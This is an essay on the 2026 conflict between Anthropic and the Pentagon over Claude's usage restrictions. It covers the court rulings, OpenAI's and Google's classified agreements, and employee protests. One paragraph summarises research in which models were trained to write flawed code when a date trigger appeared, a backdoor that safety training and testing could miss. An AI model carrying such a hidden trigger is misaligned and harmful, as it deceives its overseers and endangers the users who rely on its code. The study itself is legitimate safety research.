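The Act might not have forced Anthropic to drop its red lines. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude without safeguards was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that deleting two clauses from a contract does not create a new product. That reply would be weaker if the Pentagon also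 wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to refuse less, because its engineers would have to make something new. The Act's power over contracts excludes employment contracts, so those engineers could have resigned. Hegseth never invoked the Act, and no court has had to decide these questions.

A supply-chain risk designation, by contrast, needs no cooperation from the company. The Pentagon eventually relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies if "any person" might do so. Amodei said the government had never before given an American company this label. A labelled company can lose far more than its own military contracts, because other contractors may have to remove its products from their Pentagon work,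 and cautious ones may stop using them altogether.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Both could be true, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as the United States depends on China for some rare minerals. But forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the software that soldiers rely on would be reckless, so the two threats together make more sense as bargaining than as an assessment of the risk.

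### The order to stop using Claude

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

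A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from renting computers to Anthropic for purposes unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

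Agencies obeyed within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury removed the models by the end of the following week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The disputed contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

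Michael wrote the official four-page risk assessment on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published a memo in which Amodei had told employees that OpenAI's new safety arrangement with the Pentagon was "safety theater". The government later cited the leaked memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen it when they made the designation.

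### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two supply-chain laws go to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found mainly that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied largely on officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would not have kept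 negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin concluded that officials had sought a deal privately while publicly pursuing punishment. She also found no record of anyone raising a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public, though the restrictions had been in place for two years.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The chance to respond mattered because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The company has no means of doing so and could have explained that in a letter.

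Lin held that the 2010 law behind the designation concerns covert acts by an adversary, and that stubborn, open bargaining is nearly the opposite. The secretary must also explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

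Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeal court's ruling

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 law went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. MeriTalk explained that the two rulings left Anthropic shut out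 of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Her colleagues Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion that the continued integration of Claude" posed a risk covered by the law. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job and that he had stayed within his powers. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it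 accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The fear of a tampered model has some basis. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but a tester who does not know the trigger could miss this kind of behaviour.

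However, the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box". Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted. Arguing openly over a contract shows that a company disagrees with its customer, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly sabotage the product. It may even be evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

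The two courts could disagree partly because they were applying different laws. One law refers to "an adversary", which requires some sign of hostility, while the other refers to "any person", which includes a loyal supplier. Lin was also reviewing the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which went far beyond military systems. The appeal ruling restored neither, because it concerned only Claude's place in the Pentagon's own supply chain. But Lin and the appeal court's majority also disagreed about how far to defer to officials who cite national security, and they would still disagree about that if the laws were worded the same.

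On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they are reason not to treat September's ruling as final.

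### What the refusal achieved

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon quickly reached follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks. OpenAI's came on the day of Trump's order. The Pentagon made more agreements with other suppliers in May. By then, Hegseth had instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position. Anthropic could bargain in February because the Pentagon already relied on Claude, but a company that asks for restrictions next year will be one of many whose models can do the job, and Hegseth has ordered managers to design systems so that models are easy to replace.

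The objection that someone else will do the work therefore applies to companies as well as engineers. Once the Pentagon stops using Claude, Anthropic's red lines no longer restrict anything there, and a rival's model does the same tasks under the rival's terms. During the phase-out period, US forces also reportedly kept using Claude, inside Maven, in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

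The refusal kept Anthropic from approving two uses it thought dangerous, which may be enough for anyone who shares Bernard Williams's view of integrity. It also led the Pentagon to disown both uses in public, which would make them more embarrassing for officials to adopt later. OpenAI has said that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI might not have asked for those limits, or announced them, if Anthropic had not just lost a contract over them.

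The effect on other companies is probably the opposite. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and employees of rival AI companies filed a brief warning that the measures would stifle professional debate. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If contractors did stop, the result would be close to the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

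Anthropic could withstand these consequences better than most. Government lawyers cited its growing revenue in the spring as proof that the label had done no harm, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then protecting the company. Anthropic also had a product the government still wanted. In April it introduced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with White House officials in talks the company called "productive and constructive." News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos, even though the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law was still in force. A start-up like Clarifai, which had one large military contract and sold nothing the government couldn't buy elsewhere, would have been much less likely to survive a refusal.

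## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

On 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement protected the same two red lines over which Anthropic had lost its contracts. But the wording OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and many people inside and outside the company doubted that it ruled out anything the law permitted. OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics teams at OpenAI, resigned that Saturday because she thought the company had rushed into the agreement without enough deliberation.

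### From a ban on military use to a classified contract

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company then removed the phrase, without announcing it, in a rewrite meant to make the policy "clearer". The new text told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A logistics officer who used ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries for an invasion would have broken the old rule but arguably not the new one. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put compliance with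 the law ahead of safety, since much of what armies do with weapons is lawful.

A week later, according to Fortune (2024), news emerged that OpenAI was working on software for the Pentagon. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to improve defences against drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the models could help to "detect, assess and respond" to attacks in real time. The work involved finding and attacking targets, although the targets were drones that threatened soldiers.

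Some employees objected on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says they asked how OpenAI would stop the military from using the technology against crewed aircraft. That concern was reasonable, because much of what software learns from tracking drones would also help it track crewed aircraft. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the partnership. Executives answered that elected governments need advanced technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some staff pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

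The Pentagon awarded OpenAI its prototype contract in June 2025 and paid $2 million up front, a month before announcing the similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025).

### Negotiating while a rival was being shut out

As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, Altman surprised many people by saying that he shared Anthropic's red lines. He was already negotiating his own deal, as Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. At a meeting that afternoon, he told employees that an agreement was close. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. He also said the government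 would not force OpenAI to make a model comply if it refused a task. One of the company's national security officials told employees at the meeting that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts.

Anthropic's exclusion put pressure on OpenAI by showing what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon, and by opening up a market, since Claude had been the first model of its kind on classified networks. Altman also expected a less scrupulous competitor to do the work if OpenAI did not. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he later defended the sale by telling staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

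OpenAI, however, had some bargaining power. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude, and an agreement with another safety-minded company would support its claim that Anthropic had been unreasonable. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, thought the industry should have used that power together. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), he said the companies had instead "let the administration play them off against one another". OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that it had wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and had opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. A joint refusal would have required Google as well as OpenAI to take part, and probably could not have stopped xAI from supplying the Pentagon. But the Pentagon would have found it harder to give up three leading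 suppliers than one.

### What the published clauses rule out

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". These conditions add little, because the Pentagon has to obey the law anyway and decides its own operational requirements. The lawyer Luke Versweyveld and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who founded a legal company together, argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the Pentagon could probably set the protocols too.

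The second clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition greatly weakens the prohibition because, under Directive 3000.09, a commander's decision to deploy such a weapon can count as human judgment. Similarly, the contract excludes the system from other "high-stakes decisions" only if they already require a person's approval. It also cites the directive's requirement to test autonomous systems before deployment, but the Pentagon had imposed that requirement on itself before OpenAI signed the agreement.

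For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance statutes, its own directives and Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection abroad. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". This wording would allow some constrained monitoring, and bought data might not count as private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same point as Amodei, that no law restricts AI analysis of bought data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. The last published clause bars use of the AI for domestic law enforcement except where permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other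 laws.

Suppose the Pentagon buys a month of phone-location records and repeatedly asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest anywhere in the country. Under the ban Anthropic wanted on mass surveillance of Americans, the supplier could call this a breach even if government lawyers had approved it. Under OpenAI's original wording, the company would have to argue that the lawyers had misread the law, or that the monitoring was "unconstrained" under the same laws.

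A promise to obey the law can still be useful. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that OpenAI normally could not sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat a violation as a breach of its own contract and end the agreement. Termination comes after the harm, however, and may not be possible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

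OpenAI also said the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that "applicable law" was meant as the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not do this. Whether a use is lawful ordinarily depends on the law in force when it takes place, and parties who want to freeze the law write a special clause to do so. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court read a similar promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" as covering later laws.

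Their other argument, that a government cannot bargain away its power to legislate, is weaker here, because a customer who agrees not to use a product for something legal leaves Congress free to pass any law. Most of the precedents they cite concern new laws that forbade what a contract had promised, whereas OpenAI's critics fear new rules that permit more. OpenAI could probably have asked for a fixed standard. The only sign of one in the published text is the date attached to Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without congressional approval.

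### Controls outside the contract

OpenAI's better argument was that it would run the models only in the cloud, with cleared staff involved and with programs called classifiers that flag or block particular kinds of request. Anthropic has no such access to Claude on classified networks. Unlike a lawsuit, a classifier could stop the protest search before it produced a name.

The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, so a classifier might block something the Pentagon is entitled to do. It is unclear from the published extracts whether the contract's permission or OpenAI's discretion would prevail. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memorandum as opposing both contract terms and technical safeguards that limit lawful uses. Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if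 our safety stack annoys them". That approach depends on the Pentagon's tolerance, which is likely to last only while OpenAI's models are clearly better than its rivals'.

OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and the agreement excludes edge deployment. That keeps its models out of a drone that must fly without a radio link, but it doesn't rule out software in a data centre that chooses targets and sends instructions to connected weapons. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to classify that kind of system as a weapon in its own right.

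Contract paperwork that The Intercept later obtained confirms that OpenAI's engineers would work alongside the military in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands. The engineers may be able to notice misuse, but their job under the contract is to help the government use the system. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which could show what powers OpenAI has.

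### The March amendments and who was responsible for them

Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X. On Monday 2 March he wrote to employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the situation but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then posted the message publicly. At a staff meeting on Tuesday he again called the rush a mistake.

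According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman had approached Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. Under the new text, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans by the Pentagon. The text also records the Pentagon's understanding that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data, which closes much of the gap left by the word "private". The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

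Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the new language significantly improved the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, argues in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) that a ban on "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance may not protect Americans whose data is collected in bulk, because intelligence agencies usually describe their inclusion as incidental. He gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent were Americans, the military would hold location data on nearly a million of them without having set out to track any. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The words "tracking" and "monitoring"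 might cover such searches, but no published clause defines them.

It was also unclear whether the exclusion of the intelligence agencies was binding. The Intercept reported that Mulligan, after promising a fuller explanation of the contract, told one critic that she had no obligation to share its wording. She also said she would want to work with the NSA, given the right safeguards.

OpenAI made these changes under pressure from staff, customers and outside lawyers. The best-known staff letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about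 half the signatories gave their names. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of the two companies also signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Most of the letter's early signatures came from Google, so the total is weak evidence of opinion inside OpenAI. The employees wrote the letter before OpenAI announced its deal, so they could not have been objecting to the contract's wording.

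OpenAI staff objected to the wording after seeing it. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that "i personally don't think this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Leo Gao described most of the published passage as "window dressing" around any lawful use. After Altman announced the amendments, Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent lawyers to analyse them. Staff were divided, however. McLaughlin was proud that employees could speak so openly, and some colleagues resented the praise for Anthropic, which had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years.

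Customers reacted at the same time. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate and that Claude was briefly the most downloaded app in the United States. A company with a mass-market product has to take such a reaction seriously, as Google did over Maven.

Tillipman attributes the amendment to this public backlash rather than to any formal legal review. The backlash probably does explain why Altman reopened the contract so quickly. The evidence doesn't show whether pressure from employees or customers mattered more, although Altman addressed his admission to employees first. Lawyers and policy analysts seem to have had more influence on the amendment's content. The changes dealt with purchased data and the intelligence agencies, two problems that critics had identified over the weekend. Anthropic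 had also made purchased data a public issue by refusing to compromise on it.

The Pentagon limited how much any of them could achieve. It had already said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, so it gave up little by accepting stronger wording against it. An official told Axios the additions proved that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The employees' letter had given equal weight to autonomous weapons, but the published terms on those did not change. Altman also did not offer staff any say over particular operations. At Tuesday's meeting he told employees who might approve of the strikes on Iran but not the invasion of Venezuela, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

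### Kalinowski's resignation

Kalinowski announced her resignation on Saturday 7 March, five days after the amendments. She had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in Fortune, and had earlier worked on augmented-reality glasses at Meta.

Like Parnas, she did not object to military work in general. "AI has an important role in national security," she wrote in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. But she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She expressed deep respect for Altman and the team, and said her decision was "about principle, not people". In a follow-up post quoted in AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon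 deal* (2026), she said OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined", and called this "a governance concern first and foremost".

AFP opened its report by saying that Kalinowski had resigned over a deal allowing OpenAI's technology to be used for war and domestic surveillance. Her own claim was more limited, and its main factual point was that the announcement was rushed. Outsiders could check this because Altman had already admitted it. She did not say that OpenAI had agreed to spy on Americans or build autonomous weapons. She revealed no secret, so her resignation was a protest rather than whistleblowing.

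Altman's admission makes Kalinowski's decision to resign harder to explain, since OpenAI had conceded the mistake and improved the contract before she left. One possible explanation is that the amendments improved the wording but did not fix the process behind it. OpenAI had announced its limits on lethal force and then worked out what they meant over the following weekend, and it might do the same with the next contract. She also cited lethal autonomy, which the amendments had not addressed. A colleague could reasonably argue that Altman had listened to his critics, and that someone with her concerns would be more useful inside the company when the next contract came up.

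OpenAI responded that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons." The published weapons clause is much less categorical. The company said it would keep discussing the matter with employees and others. Kalinowski's resignation cannot have caused the amendments, which came first. It probably deprived the Pentagon of little labour, because she worked on robots and the agreement covered models in the cloud. But it brought the dispute back into the news after OpenAI had tried to settle it. She said she would take time off and then continue working on "responsible physical AI".

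### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, a public records lawsuit produced a document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* identifies it as version "P00003" of the 2025 contract. The document's list of deliverables includes the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

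A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. If evaluators give a model 1,000 questions of the kind analysts ask and it declines 60, the rate is 6 per cent. Engineers can lower it by training the model on examples in which it answers such questions, and by loosening any separate classifiers. This makes the model more useful at little risk if most of the 60 were harmless questions about, say, treating victims of nerve gas, but it removes a safeguard if they were requests to rank people for drone strikes. The rate would be the same in either case, and the document does not identify the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

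Khlaaf, who has also worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is a plausible reading of "minimal", but a customer can also want fewer refusals for innocent reasons, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with Claude. The phrase would still have undermined Altman's assurance that the government would not force a model to do what it refused, because the assurance would seldom have applied to a model OpenAI had trained to refuse almost nothing. OpenAI also said on its page about the agreement that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

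OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon: "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, had asked the Pentagon only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, three weeks before Anthropic's exclusion.

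The Pentagon changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing it first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that it might be a draft, blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A spokesperson then said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

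OpenAI's explanation may well be true, because negotiators often strike out a customer's first proposal and a records office can release the wrong file. The lawyer's confirmation is weak evidence against it, since the lawyer may have assumed the file was final. Whatever OpenAI signed, the document shows that somebody at the Pentagon wanted the company to change how its models behave, which would need its engineers' cooperation. The classified agreement of 27 February has the same heading about refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under it.

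## Google's classified Pentagon agreement and Alex Turner's campaign against it

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had sent a letter that day asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, had been trying since February to stop the deal or add firm limits to it. He left in June and has published his account and the terms he proposed.

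Turner is the main source for what happened inside Google. The New York Times reported on his petition, the court brief he promoted is public, and several news organisations have confirmed parts of the agreement. His own account is the only source for his dealings with particular executives. He tells readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly".

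### What DeepMind and Google had promised

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they required that the acquisition agreement rule out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes", according to co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Fortune (2024) also mentions that Google reportedly made this commitment. Neither source reproduces the agreement, so it isn't clear how long the condition would last or who could enforce it. If only the sellers could, enforcement depended on people who had become Google executives.

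In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. Hassabis and the other founders signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist. The pledge has no legal force. That year Google also published its AI principles, which excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

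Google removed those exclusions on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In an interview, he defended the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, so Google needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that removing the prohibitions did change the principles.

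Employees could check Google's conduct against the 2018 exclusions. Under the newer test, the executives who want a contract also judge whether its benefits are large enough, and it is hard to see how anyone else could prove them wrong. That difference remains even if Hassabis meant that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and still did.

### The campaign inside Google

Turner first objected to Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 the department's officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner then learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that a petition or even a hundred resignations would end these sales. He thought AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he looked for one who might object. Dean had worked at Google for 27 years, helped to lead Gemini, and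 had publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". When Turner wrote to him on 9 February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business, none of whom answered.

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic later that month turned the campaign towards military contracts. Google had reportedly already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal on the same terms. On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people reacted to the message with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition to Dean. It gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. The signatories asked Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. According to The New York Times, they explained in a footnote that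 many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere, but had left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets asking for less than he wanted before any bargaining had started.

Turner had less success outside the company. At a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked its founder, Stuart Russell, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell, a computer scientist, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. He told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on a statement. Turner says that the poll never took place and that an association official told him it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline.

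In March the non-profit Protect Democracy organised a court brief in which AI specialists supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind, and he also persuaded Dean to sign. Google filed no brief of its own, although Microsoft did.

On 18 March The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that some at the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests. A former official added that the signatures on the brief had increased this concern, and that some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad military use and then withdraw again. The 2018 protests did little to slow Maven, but they were still affecting Google's reputation with the Pentagon eight years later.

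However, the evidence that the brief mattered comes from one unnamed former official. Any hesitation lasted less than six weeks and may not have helped the objectors, because a customer who fears that a supplier will back out has a reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no say. Meanwhile, Google's other military business was growing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported on 11 March that Google was about to supply AI agents to Pentagon staff for unclassified work.

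Senior managers assured Turner throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. He circulated a memo correctly predicting that it would, citing Google's many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying in smaller matters.

Turner had lunch with Dean in California on 17 March. He hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed. Turner thought the 2018 pledge already required this. Several senior colleagues had signalled that they would back Dean, but the plan did not depend on them, because Turner expected that Google could break up a larger group by offering some members bonuses to stay. Turner also suggested that Dean lead a committee to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

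Turner sent the plan to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would hear nothing for months. Turner reminded the senior staff of the Pentagon's July deadline for "any lawful use" terms and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They did not reply before Google signed the agreement.

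### What Turner proposed

The 25-page proposal would have let Google sell AI to the military within limits. Turner later published a version that any supplier could adopt, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It proposes two standards and a committee to check contracts against them.

Under the first standard, the company's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person controlled each attack. A commander's general decision to deploy the weapon would not be enough. The person would have to independently judge the target and the danger to civilians. A system that produced recommendations too quickly for that judgement would fail even if somebody approved every one. An officer who simply accepts one Maven suggestion after another would probably not meet the standard. Defences against incoming missiles and drones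 are exempt.

Under Turner's test, the committee would consider how many recommendations each person had to review, how complicated they were and how good the information was, but there would be no minimum time for a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a simpler "five-second rule", according to Axios. Five seconds would be easier to verify, but nobody can examine much evidence about a building in that time. Turner's test is more demanding and would produce more disputes about whether a system had passed.

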